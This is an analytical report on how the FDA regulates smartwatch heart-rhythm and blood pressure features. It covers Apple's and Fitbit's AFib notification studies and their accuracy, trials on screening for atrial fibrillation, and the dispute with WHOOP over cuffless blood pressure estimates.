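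5. **Labeling** must describe what the device measures, what hardware it needs, how it did in clinical testing, when it may perform poorly and how to interpret results. Apple's instructions, for instance, warn about movement, cold and dark tattoos on the wrist.

The labeling rule is also why anyone can look up the 45 out of 57. No such rule applies to a recovery score.

The controls set no minimum accuracy. A later company could submit a feature whose alerts are right 70% of the time, and the FDA would have to decide whether that was close enough to the accuracy of devices already on sale. The controls also do not require the maker to study users after release, though the general duty to report injuries still applies. The FDA declined to exempt the new device type from 510(k) review, so every competitor has to submit its evidence before selling.

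### What the feature is for, and for whom

The FDA authorized the notification for the specific uses and users listed in its indications for use. People can use it without a prescription, so no doctor decides whether it suits a particular person or explains what an alert means. This makes the instructions and the user testing especially important.

The minimum age of 22 matches device law, which counts patients as pediatric until their 22nd birthday, according to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Viz HCM*, a later decision on heart software. Apple had also enrolled nobody younger in its study. The indications exclude people already diagnosed with AFib too. Misreading the watch could harm them most, because a week without notifications might persuade them to stop their medication. Apple left people on anticlotting drugs out of the study, but the indications do not exclude them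 if they have no AFib diagnosis.

The feature looks for AFib "opportunistically", when it happens to have enough data. The indications state that it will not report every episode and that getting no notification does not rule out disease. This warning is important, given the 49 people whose AFib produced no matching alert, but it is hard to get across because people tend to assume that a health monitor would alert them if something were wrong.

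Apple does not present the notification as a diagnosis. The feature may "supplement the decision for AFib screening" alongside the user's other risk factors, but may not replace ordinary methods of diagnosis or treatment. The regulation describes all devices of this type as "not intended to provide a diagnosis".

This did not make it a wellness product, because software can be a device even if it leaves the final diagnosis to a doctor, as a laboratory blood test usually does. The exclusion for lifestyle software does not apply either, because a message that sends people to be tested for AFib is plainly related to diagnosing it. It is also related to prevention, since the main reason to find AFib early is to prevent strokes.

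The disclaimers affected the evidence Apple needed. A company that claimed to diagnose AFib would have to show that its product could replace an ECG, whereas Apple had to show that its alerts were usually right and that users understood them. Because Apple also said that the absence of an alert did not rule out AFib, it did not have to prove that the watch detects most cases.

The feature can be classified differently under another country's law. According to Apple's instructions, Roszdravnadzor, the Russian health regulator, does not consider it a medical device. The Russian section of the instructions describes the feature almost identically to the American one.

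### The companion ECG app

Apple filed a second De Novo request on August 14, 2018, for an app that records an ECG on the watch. The irregular heartbeat notification runs in the background, but the user has to take an ECG by holding a finger on the watch's crown for 30 seconds. Electrodes in the watch pick up the heart's electrical signal, and the app labels the recording as normal rhythm, AFib or inconclusive. The software firm Innolitics has republished the FDA's summary of its review.

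For this study, Apple recruited 602 people at five sites, about half of them in AFib at the time, and recorded a watch ECG and a standard 12-lead ECG at the same time. Three cardiologists interpreted the recordings without seeing the app's results. The app detected 98.3% of AFib recordings (its sensitivity) and correctly identified 99.6% of normal ones (its specificity), exceeding the goals of 90% and 92%.

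Those figures exclude recordings that the app or the cardiologists could not classify. The app labeled four AFib recordings as normal. At 98.3% sensitivity, that implies the calculation included about 240 AFib recordings, although the AFib group had 301 people. The app seems to have been very accurate when it classified a recording, but its result is inconclusive when the heart rate is above 120 or below 50 beats per minute, even during AFib.

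The summary also illustrates what user testing involves. Apple tested 50 people in three groups: 17 with AFib, 17 younger adults without it, and 16 people aged 65 or over without it. The errors that mattered most were those in which someone failed to seek care because they misunderstood the result or the app's limits.

The FDA created a separate regulation for ECG software, 21 CFR 870.2345. Its controls resemble those for pulse software but are more specific about accuracy. The maker of ECG software must report sensitivity and either specificity or positive predictive value, and must test the algorithm on recordings that experts have already labeled. The maker of pulse software must establish only "performance characteristics", with no particular measures required, so the FDA could accept a study built around predictive value.

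### How later products joined the class

A De Novo grant takes effect immediately, but the FDA can take years to write it into the Code of Federal Regulations. It did so for ECG software in January 2022, more than three years after an authorization that Medtech Insight's *FDA Codifies Down-Classification For Devices Such As The Apple Watch ECG App* calls controversial. Companies could cite Apple's devices in a 510(k) before this step.

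Fitbit's heartbeat notification entered the class through the 510(k) route. Its AccessGUDID record, *Fitbit Irregular Rhythm Notifications*, repeats Apple's indications almost word for word, including the warning that the feature will not report every episode. The copying makes sense because Fitbit had to demonstrate equivalence. Apple also used the 510(k) route to revise its own notification feature, and RegDataLab's *Apple, Inc* lists clearances in October 2021 and July 2023.

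Apple's AFib History, cleared in June 2022, broadened the class further. It is only for people diagnosed with AFib, whom the original notification excludes. It estimates the percentage of time the wearer has spent in AFib and displays the trend beside lifestyle information, but does not send alerts. The FDA still accepted version 2.0 of the notification feature as the equivalent device. Both analyze pulse data and give information for identifying irregular rhythms, and the regulation's definition does not specify who the users are.

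The new purpose required new evidence. According to Innolitics' *Atrial Fibrillation History Feature*, Apple compared the weekly estimates with ECG patches on 413 people. The estimates were too high by 0.67 percentage points on average, and for 92.9% of people they were within five points of the patch. Errors were larger for a few people, and the 95% limits of agreement ran from about 11 points too low to 13 too high. The feature uses a neural network to classify the pulse, but this did not change its device class or add any special controls, because 870.2790 does not distinguish machine learning from other algorithms.

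### The 2026 order on machine learning

The FDA does make that distinction in a newer regulation, 21 CFR 870.2380, for "cardiovascular machine learning-based notification software", which was the subject of the September 2026 reports about AI that flags possible heart conditions. The Federal Register order took effect on September 11, 2026, but it codified a classification that, as Blankenship noted, had applied since August 3, 2023. The FDA's news list, *CDRH New*, included the notice on September 10 among routine items on user fees and device tracking.

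The 2023 decision concerned Viz HCM, hospital software that checks a 12-lead ECG for signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle. Software in this class checks for a single condition and recommends follow-up, but does not diagnose it. The definition excludes software meant to detect arrhythmias, so AFib notifications remain under the 2018 rules.

The FDA added a risk that had not appeared on Apple's list: a model may be biased, or may fail on patients unlike those it learned from. The controls for machine learning are correspondingly stricter about data:

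| | Pulse software (870.2790) | ECG software (870.2345) | Cardiovascular machine learning (870.2380) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First device | Apple's heartbeat notification | Apple's ECG app | Viz HCM |
| Test data | Expected conditions of use | Expected conditions, plus recordings already labeled by experts | Real-world data independent of training, from at least three sites not used in training |
| Results by subgroup | Not specified | Not specified | Required for sites, relevant demographic groups and recording equipment |
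| User testing | Correct use, interpretation, and when to seek care | The same | Risk of misinterpreting the output |

The Viz HCM study is a good argument for requiring subgroup results. The software found 68.4% of cases overall, but that average hides differences between men (75.0%) and women (61.2%) and among the three hospitals that supplied the test data (57.5% to 73.9%). The new rule still leaves room for interpretation. It requires "geographically diverse" sites, but two of the three hospitals in Viz's own study were in the Boston area and the third was in nearby Salem.

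If two in every thousand patients had hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, only 13.7% of Viz HCM's positive results would be correct. The FDA accepted so many false alarms because follow-up tests carry little risk and doctors often miss the condition. Apple's irregular heartbeat notifications were correct far more often, but that rate depends on how common the condition is among the people tested as well as on the quality of the software.

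The class has since grown to cover software that checks for signs of heart failure, high blood pressure and other conditions. Innolitics' *21 CFR 870.2380* lists seven product codes, including one for software that predicts the risk of AFib, so the ban on detecting arrhythmias evidently still allows software to estimate who is likely to have one.

In September 2025 Apple brought its hypertension notification to market under this class. The FDA (2025) agreed that the watch feature, which reads consumers' pulses at home, was substantially equivalent to Viz HCM, which reads 12-lead ECGs for hospital clinicians. Apple's model learned general features of the pulse signal from more than 86,000 people, then learned to recognize hypertension from about 9,800 who had also measured their blood pressure at home. It looks for patterns over 30-day periods and sends a notification without giving a blood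 pressure reading.

The feature detects 41.2% of people with hypertension and wrongly flags 7.7% of those without it. It is less accurate on both measures than the hospital software it was compared with. Yet in a population where 31.4% have hypertension, 70.9% of its alerts would be correct because the condition is so common. The FDA concluded that the differences between the two products raised no new questions of safety or effectiveness and that existing controls could address those differences.

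The FDA set those controls for a clinicians' product, Viz's software, which the company had tested on 16 clinical users. The regulation requires makers only to evaluate the risk that intended users will misinterpret the output. The 2018 rule for heartbeat notifications also requires proof that users know when to seek medical care. The FDA can ask for such proof during a 510(k) review, but the newer regulation does not explicitly require it, even though Apple's hypertension feature depends on ordinary people knowing what to do with an alert.

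## What studies of heartbeat notifications found

The FDA authorized Apple's heartbeat notification in September 2018 based on a sub-study, while the full Apple Heart Study was still running. The New England Journal of Medicine published the full results fourteen months later, and a Fitbit study of similar design followed in 2022. Together the two studies enrolled about 875,000 people. They are the best evidence on how often an alert is right, but neither had a comparison group, so they can't show whether alerts make people healthier.

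### The Apple and Fitbit Heart Studies

Apple recruited 419,297 watch owners in eight months and monitored them for a median of 117 days. CMA Joule, a subsidiary of the Canadian Medical Association, noted that their mean age was 41 and only 16% were older than 54. The app notified 2,161 people, or 0.52%, according to the study's abstract as quoted by WRAL TechWire. The app then offered them the same follow-up as in the sub-study, a video visit and an ECG patch.

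Lubitz, Faranesh and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Atrial Fibrillation in a Large Population Using Wearable Devices*, followed nearly the same steps with 455,699 Fitbit users. Fitbit's algorithm is stricter than Apple's, which samples the pulse less often and tolerates one normal recording. Fitbit's divides the pulse signal into five-minute windows that start two and a half minutes apart, and sends an alert only if 11 in a row are irregular. This takes 30 minutes of unbroken irregular pulse while the wearer is still.

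| | Apple Heart Study | Fitbit Heart Study |
|---|---|---|
| People enrolled | 419,297 | 455,699 |
| Typical age | 41 (mean) | 47 (median) |
| Notified | 2,161 (0.52%) | 4,728 (1.0%) |
| Returned a usable ECG patch | 450 (21% of those notified) | 1,057 (22%) |
| AFib on the patch at any time | 153 (34%) | 340 (32%) |
| AFib on the ECG during a new alert (positive predictive value) | 72 of 86 people (84%) | 221 of 225 people (98%) |
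| 95% confidence interval for that figure | 76% to 92% | 95.5% to 99.5% |

Fitbit's stricter rule probably explains part of its higher predictive value, though Lubitz and colleagues caution that the two groups of participants may have differed. They also excluded 16 people whose ECGs the cardiologists couldn't evaluate. If all 16 alerts had been false, Fitbit's predictive value would drop to 92%, still above Apple's. Each company paid for its own study, but academics at Massachusetts General Hospital did the statistical analysis for Fitbit's.

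Neither study measured how often a person's first alert is right. Everyone who wore a patch had already had one alert, and as Lubitz and colleagues point out, such people are more likely to have AFib than the average user, which raises the predictive value. The share of patches that found any AFib, about a third in both studies, is too low an estimate because of the delay before people put on the patch, about two weeks in Apple's study and nearly three in Fitbit's. For Apple's feature, the true figure for first alerts probably lies between a third and 84%.

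Dropout makes the range harder to narrow. About four in five of the people alerted never contributed usable ECG data. In Apple's study, 1,216 of the 2,161 people alerted never started the first video visit, MedTech Dive reported. Doctors then excluded others, including 174 who had already been diagnosed with AFib.

The bias could run in either direction. Fitbit users who attended the first visit were slightly younger and had fewer cardiovascular problems than those who didn't, so the study may have lost some of the people most likely to have AFib. The most common reason people gave for skipping the visit was that they had gone to their own doctor instead. But in Fitbit's final survey, about a third of the alerted people who had attended a visit reported a new AFib diagnosis, compared with about a quarter of those who hadn't. This suggests that the dropouts had AFib somewhat less often, or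 at least found out about it less often. If no dropouts had AFib, only 7% of all notified people in either study would have had it. The survey answers rule that out, but they come from about a third of the people Fitbit notified and don't establish the actual rate.

### The same alert in younger and older users

Even a very accurate feature will produce mostly false alerts if few of its users have the disease. Suppose a watch alerts 80% of the people who have AFib (its sensitivity) and sends no alert to 99.5% of the people who don't (its specificity). These are made-up figures, chosen to be easy to work with. For every 100,000 users, the results depend on how common AFib is:

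| | 0.2% have AFib | 5% have AFib |
|---|---|---|
| People with AFib | 200 | 5,000 |
| Correct alerts | 160 | 4,000 |
| False alerts | 499 | 475 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 24% | 89% |

The number of false alerts is nearly the same in both groups, because most people in each are free of AFib, but the number of correct alerts differs. In general, if s is the sensitivity, c the specificity and p the share of users with the disease, the positive predictive value is sp / (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)).

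Apple's feature seems to have had a specificity above 99.5% among younger users. MobiHealthNews' *Apple Heart Study results* gives an alert rate of 0.16% for participants under 40 and more than 3% for those over 65. Even if every alert to someone under 40 was false, the specificity in that group was at least 99.8% over the four months or so of monitoring. Most of those alerts could still be false if undiagnosed AFib is rare enough in the group. If one in 2,000 people under 40 had it and the watch caught 80% of them, 0.04% of the group would have received a correct alert, a quarter of the 0.16% who received any alert.

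The overall predictive values therefore describe older users better than younger ones. People aged 65 or over made up 12% of Fitbit's participants but received 44% of its alerts. A 30-year-old who reads that 84% or 98% of alerts are correct has little reason to think the figure applies to them. If a product sells mostly to young people, buyers would learn much more from a breakdown by age than from one overall number.

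The studies used to judge accuracy can make this problem worse. *Accuracy of Smartwatches in the Detection of Atrial Fibrillation*, a 2025 review, pooled 26 studies in which the median age was 66.5 and about 11% of patients had AFib. With the same illustrative sensitivity and specificity, 95% of alerts in such a group would be correct, but a company that truthfully quoted that figure could still mislead most of its customers.

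The measured predictive values were slightly lower for people aged 65 or over, at 78% in Apple's study and 97% in Fitbit's. If specificity stayed the same, predictive value should rise with age because AFib becomes more common. But specificity probably falls, since extra heartbeats and other rhythm disorders also become more common with age and can produce optical sensor readings that resemble AFib. The older groups were also small, and everyone in them had already had one alert, so AFib rates may have differed less between age groups than they do among all users.

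### Missed cases and darker skin

Fitbit designed its algorithm to avoid false alarms, so it misses more AFib. Among people whose patches recorded AFib, the algorithm detected it in 67.6% during the same week. The algorithm works only when the wearer is still, so about three-quarters of the first alerts that week came during sleep, but 22% of the people with AFib had it only while awake. The detection rate is probably lower among users in general, because everyone in this calculation had previously had the kind of irregular pulse that the algorithm can detect.

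*Smart Watches Detect Atrial Fibrillation After Stroke, Sensitivity Depends Episode Duration* (Uhe, 2026) discusses a trial of two smartwatches in people who had recently had a stroke. The watches could detect AFib, but their sensitivity depended largely on how long the episodes lasted and how long patients wore the watch. A missed case is especially serious for these patients because AFib may have caused their stroke and could cause another.

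Apple's final survey probably overcounted new AFib diagnoses. According to MedTech Dive, 404 respondents who had received an alert reported a new diagnosis, as did 3,070 who had never received one. If accurate, these figures would be a much worse result for the watch, because 88% of the new diagnoses would have come without a warning from it. But 1% is an implausibly high rate of new AFib over a few months for people with a mean age of 41, so many respondents had probably misunderstood the question or reported an old diagnosis.

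Darker skin absorbs more of the sensor's light, but evidence on how skin tone affects accuracy is limited. *Race Correction and Algorithmic Bias in Atrial Fibrillation Wearable Technologies* criticizes the Fitbit researchers for checking accuracy across age groups but not racial groups.

A breakdown of predictive value by race would help only partly. If darker skin weakens the signal and the software discards weak recordings, it would miss AFib rather than send false alerts. Both companies gave patches only to people who had already received an alert, so they would not have seen the missed cases. To find them, researchers would have to put ECG patches on people with a range of skin tones, whether or not the watch had alerted them.

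### False alarms, extra care and anxiety

The worst figures on false alarms come from a home ECG monitor, not a watch. *Rates and predictors of hospital visits after “Possible AF” alerts* describes 3,820 people with high blood pressure in Japan who used the monitor for three months. It displayed "possible AF" to 1,700 of them (45%), and doctors who read the recordings confirmed AFib in 220, or 13% of those who got an alert. The confirmed share was low because the monitor flagged so many people, even though its users were older and at higher risk than typical watch owners. Apple and Fitbit kept the share of users they alerted at 1% or less by requiring several irregular readings before an alert.

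*What’s the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?* estimates that there are about half a billion watches with pulse sensors worldwide. If all of them had a feature like Apple's, even the small percentage of users notified in Apple's study would amount to 2.6 million people. Offering ECG monitoring to all of those people would create an enormous amount of data for clinicians to read.

Many people seek care after an alert. Apple surveyed people 90 days after notifying them, and 64% responded. Healio's *Apple Heart Study publication offers further insights on AF detection from wearables* (2019) reports that 57% of the respondents had contacted a doctor outside the study. Of those, 28% started a new medication, 33% got a referral to a specialist and 36% had more tests. Some of this care must have been good, since many of these people had AFib. But the survey results don't show which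 treatment and tests were unnecessary, and there was no comparison group without alerts.

Anxiety is even harder to assess. In Fitbit's study, 1,124 people, or 0.25% of everyone enrolled, reported stress or anxiety from taking part. That rate includes the 99% of participants who never got an alert and had little to be anxious about. Researchers would need the rate among people who did get one, preferably split by whether they turned out to have AFib. Participants reported no serious adverse events.

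### Whether finding AFib prevents strokes

Anticoagulants, drugs that make blood less likely to clot, can prevent many of the strokes that AFib causes, but they also cause bleeding. Finding more AFib is useful only if the people diagnosed have a high enough risk of stroke to justify treatment.

The LOOP trial tested this with a far more sensitive monitor than a watch. Researchers in Denmark randomly assigned 6,004 people over 70 with at least one risk factor for stroke to usual care or a small heart monitor under the skin. The American College of Cardiology's *LOOP* (2021) reports that the monitor tripled detection of AFib. During a median follow-up of more than five years, 4.5% of the monitored group had a stroke or a clot in another artery, compared with 5.6% of the usual-care group. The hazard ratio was 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.61 to 1.05, according to the medical publisher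 EBSCO. Monitoring may therefore have reduced the rate of these events by as much as 39%, or increased it slightly.

The benefits and harms were close in size. For every 1,000 people monitored, about 166 more took anticoagulants, 11 fewer had a stroke or similar clot, and 8 more had a major bleed, based on percentages from EBSCO and the American Heart Association's *LOOP Study Data Summary Slide* (2021). Chance could explain the differences in both clots and bleeding. Death rates were almost identical.

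LOOP might understate how much watches could help prevent strokes. Its implanted monitors caught episodes as short as six minutes, and anticoagulants may prevent fewer strokes in people whose AFib is that brief. Watches tend to find longer episodes. Among Fitbit users who had another alert while wearing a patch, the median length of the longest episode was 11 hours. Lubitz and colleagues cite research linking longer episodes to a higher risk of stroke, so these people may benefit more from treatment.

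Most watch owners, however, are much younger than the people in LOOP. Doctors estimate stroke risk in AFib with the CHA₂DS₂-VASc score, which gives points for age, sex and conditions such as diabetes and heart failure. According to EBSCO's *Apple to Oranges*, they typically recommend anticoagulants at a score of 2 for men or 3 for women. A healthy 41-year-old scores 0 if male and 1 if female, so even a correct alert would normally not lead to an anticoagulant, though it might prompt the person to drink less alcohol or lose weight.

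Trials of stick-on ECG patches have not shown a clear benefit either. In GUARD-AF, researchers randomly assigned nearly 12,000 Americans aged 70 or over to 14 days of monitoring or usual care. The American College of Cardiology's *Digital Technologies For Atrial Fibrillation in Older Adults* (2025) reports that doctors diagnosed AFib in 5% of the screened group and 3.3% of the control group, but 0.7% and 0.6%, respectively, went to hospital with a stroke. The COVID-19 pandemic ended the trial early, and too few strokes occurred for a firm conclusion. A British trial of 5,040 patients with an average age of 78 found modest increases in diagnosis and in time on anticoagulants, according to the American College of Cardiology's *AMALFI* (2025).

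In January 2022 the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that advises American doctors on preventive care, concluded that there was too little evidence to weigh the benefits of screening for AFib against the harms in people aged 50 or over without symptoms. The panel did not recommend against screening, and left the choice to doctors and patients.

Researchers have since run randomized trials with watches. In one, EQUAL, they gave Apple Watches to half of 437 Dutch patients aged 65 or over with a raised risk of stroke, and asked them to wear the watch at least 12 hours a day for six months. *Enhanced Detection and Prompt Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation Using Apple Watch* reports that doctors found new AFib in 21 people with watches (9.6%) and 5 without (2.3%), a hazard ratio of 4.4 with a wide confidence interval (1.7 to 11.7). According to TCTMD's *Smartwatch Increases AF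 Diagnosis in Older, High-risk Patients*, 57% of the cases in the watch group caused no symptoms, whereas everyone diagnosed in the control group had symptoms.

EQUAL is good evidence that a watch finds AFib that doctors would otherwise have missed or found later. The patients came from cardiology clinics and had a median age of 75, so the result is weak evidence about a typical buyer. The trial produced only 26 diagnoses in total, far too few to detect an effect on strokes.

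Heartline is much larger, with 34,244 Americans aged 65 or over. Three people were randomly assigned to receive a watch for every one who wasn't. *The Heartline Experience* describes methods for keeping participants involved, including health lessons and points they could earn, which address the dropout that weakened the Apple and Fitbit studies. The trial is also designed to track treatment and outcomes, which a count of new diagnoses would miss.

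### What Class II review was meant to prove

Before Apple could sell the feature, the FDA had evidence that its alerts were usually right under the study's conditions and that people could understand them. The full Apple study supported the evidence on accuracy. Neither the FDA's review nor the full study showed that the alerts prevent strokes, or how their use by millions of people affects health and medical workloads.

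A defender of the FDA can reply that Class II review was never meant to prove that Apple's heartbeat notifications prevent strokes. Apple doesn't claim that they do, and the agency judges a device by its intended use. A thermometer maker, likewise, doesn't have to prove that taking people's temperature saves lives. FDA regulations do require a device to give clinically significant results, but the agency can reasonably count a mostly correct warning of a serious disease as clinically significant.

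This is a persuasive reading of the law. But a doctor usually decides who needs an ECG, whereas the watch checks any eligible adult who turns the feature on. It is in effect a screening program, and nobody had to show that the screening was worthwhile. The Task Force evaluates screening but has no power over what Apple sells, and the FDA, which does, required evidence here only about the alert.

Requiring proof of fewer strokes before sale would be very expensive. A trial with two equal groups would need about 12,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in risk from 5.6% to 4.5%, the difference in LOOP. Among younger users, whose risk of stroke might be a tenth as high, the trial would need about 130,000 people to detect the same proportional fall. Each trial would also take years, during which nobody could buy the feature.

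A trial after the product goes on sale is more realistic. Apple and Fitbit each recruited more than 400,000 people within months. Fitbit ran its algorithm on a central server and unlocked it only for users who had consented. A company could turn on alerts for a random half of its volunteers and use medical records to count strokes, major bleeds and unnecessary procedures in both groups.

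## The dispute over blood pressure estimates and the law that covers wellness products

WHOOP sells a screenless fitness band by subscription. In May 2025 it launched Blood Pressure Insights without FDA clearance. The feature gives wearers an estimate of their blood pressure each morning. In July 2025 the agency called it an unlawful medical device, and in June 2026 it agreed not to act against a modified version. The two sides largely agreed on what the feature did but disagreed about whether estimating blood pressure is a medical purpose in itself.

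### WHOOP's feature and the FDA's warning letter

The wearer first takes a reading with an ordinary inflatable cuff and enters it in the app. The band senses the pulse optically during sleep, and a learned model estimates blood pressure from the shape of the pulse wave, heart rate, heart rate variability and demographic data. In the morning the app displays systolic pressure (when the heart beats) and diastolic pressure (between beats), each as a range. WHOOP reports that it trained and validated the model on 32,000 sleep sessions from more than 11,000 people.

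WHOOP described its blood pressure feature in conflicting ways. Its website listed the estimates as an example of "medical-grade health & performance insights", while a disclaimer told users that the feature was not a medical device. The company also sold the feature only in its most expensive plan, with an electrocardiogram feature that the FDA had cleared. Karow, in *WHOOP, There It Is*, calls this bundling misdirection because it implies medical credibility that the company denied to the FDA. Karow, who consults for medical technology companies, also criticizes the FDA.

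The FDA met with WHOOP twice in May 2025 but failed to persuade it to seek clearance. The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2025), dated July 14, calls the blood pressure feature "adulterated" and "misbranded", legal terms that here mean only that WHOOP had no premarket approval and had not filed a 510(k).

WHOOP replied in *We Stand By Our Blood Pressure Insights Feature* that it did not intend the feature to diagnose or treat anything, and that the Cures Act therefore excluded the feature from the definition of a device. The company compared blood pressure to heart rate and other measurements that wellness products already report. In August it refused to disable the feature, according to Bloomberg's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025).

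WHOOP had some political support. Weeks before the letter, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had told Congress that he wanted every American to wear such a product within four years. FDA Law Blog's *HHS Divided* (2025) pointed out that the actions of the FDA, which is part of his department, did not match his statements.

### Is blood pressure "inherently associated" with diagnosis?

The FDA argued mainly from the product's design and did not cite any statement in which WHOOP promised to detect hypertension (high blood pressure). The feature estimates blood pressure, and the FDA wrote that such an estimate is "inherently associated with the diagnosis of hypo- and hypertension". The agency therefore concluded that WHOOP intended the feature for diagnosis, despite what the company said about sleep and recovery.

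The best support for the FDA's position was its treatment of ordinary blood pressure monitors. It had cleared monitors whose labels do not mention diagnosing hypertension, and the regulation that classifies them does not mention it either. If a drugstore cuff is a medical device simply because it measures blood pressure, it is hard to see why a wristband that estimates it should not be one.

The agency also objected to a gauge that marked a target range in green, yellow and orange, and to the sentence "Higher blood pressure may be an indicator of poor sleep." It had evidence that some people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension, and it took this as proof that the disclaimers did not work. Karow notes that the agency did not say how many people did this.

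*Blood Pressure Rising* (Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger, 2025) argues that "inherent association" would eliminate much of the wellness category. Low blood oxygen is also associated with disease, yet the FDA has separate product codes for oximeters sold for sport or wellness, and regulates the same oximeter in Class II if the maker intends it for hospitals. Karow makes a similar point about bathroom scales. The comparison is strong because doctors define obesity by weight and height, so a scale and a tape measure are enough to identify it.

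The critics have a good argument from the wording of the device definition, which covers products "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease". A product may produce a number that could help with a diagnosis but be intended for something else. But Gonzalez and colleagues go too far when they suggest that the FDA overturned precedent by looking beyond the maker's claims. The regulation on intended use expressly lists design as evidence. That evidence is unusually strong here because hypertension is little more than blood pressure that stays high. Under American guidelines, an average of at least 130 systolic or 80 diastolic is enough for a diagnosis.

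The Cures Act exclusion has two requirements, and the FDA said that WHOOP met neither. The first is that the maker intends the software to maintain or encourage a healthy lifestyle. The FDA objected that WHOOP implied a causal link between blood pressure and results such as poor sleep. This objection is unconvincing because most wellness trackers suggest that one thing they measure affects another.

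The second requirement, that the software be "unrelated to" diagnosis, is more of a problem for WHOOP. Congress could have written "not intended for diagnosis", but it chose broader words. A daily figure on the scale that doctors use to define hypertension has some relation to diagnosing it, even if the maker wants people to use the figure for training. But a resting heart rate also has some relation to diagnosis. If a court read "unrelated" that strictly, the exclusion would protect very few health measurements.

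The FDA probably had the better argument on the exclusion but the weaker one on intent, and it needed to win both. Neither side took the question to court, where the outcome would have been hard to predict, particularly because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

### The harm from a falsely normal reading

The FDA's second argument did not depend on WHOOP's intent. It said the feature would fail the wellness test even with acceptable wellness claims, because estimating blood pressure "is not a low-risk function".

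Suppose a man with hypertension sees a normal blood pressure estimate from his band every morning. At his next checkup, the cuff gives a high reading. He tells the doctor that the band has shown normal values for months, and they attribute the high reading to nerves, a real effect known as white coat hypertension. He feels fine because hypertension usually has no symptoms. His treatment starts years late or not at all, which raises his risk of a stroke, a heart attack or kidney failure.

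Karow asks what harm there is in someone with hypertension getting a rough idea of their blood pressure, since they will probably seek proper testing if they see warning signs. That is reasonable for high readings, because a false alarm leads to little more than a few minutes with a cuff, but not for falsely normal readings, which give people no warning sign to act on. Gonzalez and colleagues argue more convincingly that wrong readings from oximeters and heart rate monitors can be dangerous too, and the FDA tolerates those products. But that could equally be a reason to regulate oximeters more strictly.

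The FDA offered no evidence that WHOOP's estimates were inaccurate, and WHOOP said the agency had never questioned their accuracy. However, *Top Things to Know* (Cohen and Brady, 2025) summarizes an American Heart Association scientific statement that found the accuracy of cuffless devices uncertain. Most of these devices infer blood pressure from other signals, and their output often represents a change from the last cuff reading. Movement, posture and sensor position can distort it. The association's *CHTI Newsletter* (2026) reports that the 2025 high blood pressure guideline advises against using cuffless devices for clinical decisions until they become more precise.

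Calibration is another source of error. If a nervous user's first cuff reading is ten points too high, later estimates may be too high as well. One version of WHOOP's article on the feature specifies one cuff reading, while WHOOP's *Blood Pressure Insights*, on its Australian site, specifies three.

### Apple's hypertension notification

Apple asked the FDA for clearance in February 2025 and received it on September 11, two months after the warning letter to WHOOP. Apple's feature, unlike WHOOP's, gives no blood pressure figure. Five days after the clearance, the FDA's *Do Not Use Unauthorized Devices for Measuring Blood Pressure* (2025) told consumers to look for authorized products instead.

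Apple's main study enrolled 2,229 people with no diagnosis of hypertension. They wore a watch for 30 days and measured their blood pressure at home with an FDA-cleared cuff, and 1,863 supplied enough data. Overall, the feature detected 41.2% of hypertension cases, with a specificity of 92.3%. According to the FDA's file, it did better on the more severe stage 2 hypertension but still missed 46.3% of those cases.

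These results exceeded Apple's modest goals, which were 30% for detection and 90% for specificity, according to a file from Japan's device regulator, the PMDA. The file gives almost identical results. False alerts also accumulate with use. In a two-year study with six separate 30-day periods, specificity was 86.4%, which implies that about one in seven people without hypertension eventually received an alert.

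Researchers at the universities of Utah and Pennsylvania, among others, used a national health survey to estimate what an alert, or the lack of one, would mean for different groups of adults with no known hypertension. University of Utah Health's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch’s Ability* (2026) gives these figures:

| Group | Chance of hypertension beforehand | After an alert | With no alert |
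|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 14% | 47% | 10% |
| 60 and over | 45% | 81% | 34% |
| Hispanic adults | 24% | 63% | 17% |
| Non-Hispanic Black adults | 36% | 75% | 26% |

An alert is informative for every group, but the lack of one gives older people very little information. A 65-year-old who has never had an alert still has about a one in three chance of hypertension. The researchers worry that such people will skip screening with a cuff, the same harm the FDA described in its letter to WHOOP.

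The table's percentages match the results of applying Apple's overall accuracy to every group. In Apple's study, though, the feature detected a smaller share of cases in people under 60 than in older people (a ratio of 0.69 after adjusting for other differences) and gave them fewer false alerts. Not getting an alert may therefore be a little less reassuring for young users than the table suggests.

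FDA review produced public figures that outside researchers could use to calculate how far to trust Apple's hypertension feature, though it did not make the feature good at finding hypertension. Apple also had to test whether users understood the feature. The FDA requires the instructions for use to reflect that a user who gets no notification may still have hypertension.

### The FDA changes its policy

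The FDA's January 2026 wellness guidance includes an example of a blood pressure wristband that closely resembles WHOOP's product. In July 2025 the FDA had said that estimating blood pressure was not low-risk. Six months later it said the technology in this example "does not pose a risk" that calls for specific controls, provided the maker had validated the blood pressure values. The guidance cites no new study of accuracy or harm to explain the change.

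Karow had expected WHOOP's public appeal to Kennedy to fail and admits that prediction was wrong. The timing suggests politics played a part, but it doesn't prove that WHOOP's lobbying changed the policy, since the administration was relaxing its rules on health software generally.

The FDA ended the case with a short letter to WHOOP. In the FDA's *Closeout Letter* (2026), dated June 17, the agency cites the new guidance and changes to the product and its labeling, but does not describe the changes. Other accounts give some of the details:

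- By January, WHOOP had removed "medical-grade" from its descriptions of the feature, according to Karow.
- WHOOP moved the boundaries on the dial so that it would not appear to classify blood pressure clinically, a spokesperson told MedTech Dive.
- It removed labels that called readings normal or elevated and rewrote the text to emphasize wellness, according to Android Authority's *FDA finally backs down with its blood pressure complaints against this wearable*, which relied on a Bloomberg report.

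WHOOP called the changes "purely visual" in Fierce Biotech's *FDA drops blood pressure device enforcement against Whoop*. They may still matter, since a user who sees the word "normal" is more likely to feel reassured than one who sees only a number. But the feature still estimates blood pressure, which was the core of the FDA's case in 2025. The modified version would therefore still be a medical device under the warning letter's reasoning.

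WHOOP had argued that Congress put its blood pressure feature outside the FDA's authority, but it received only enforcement discretion. The FDA wrote that it "does not intend to enforce" the device requirements, and it has not said that the feature isn't a device. A future commissioner could revive the agency's 2025 position by revising the guidance.

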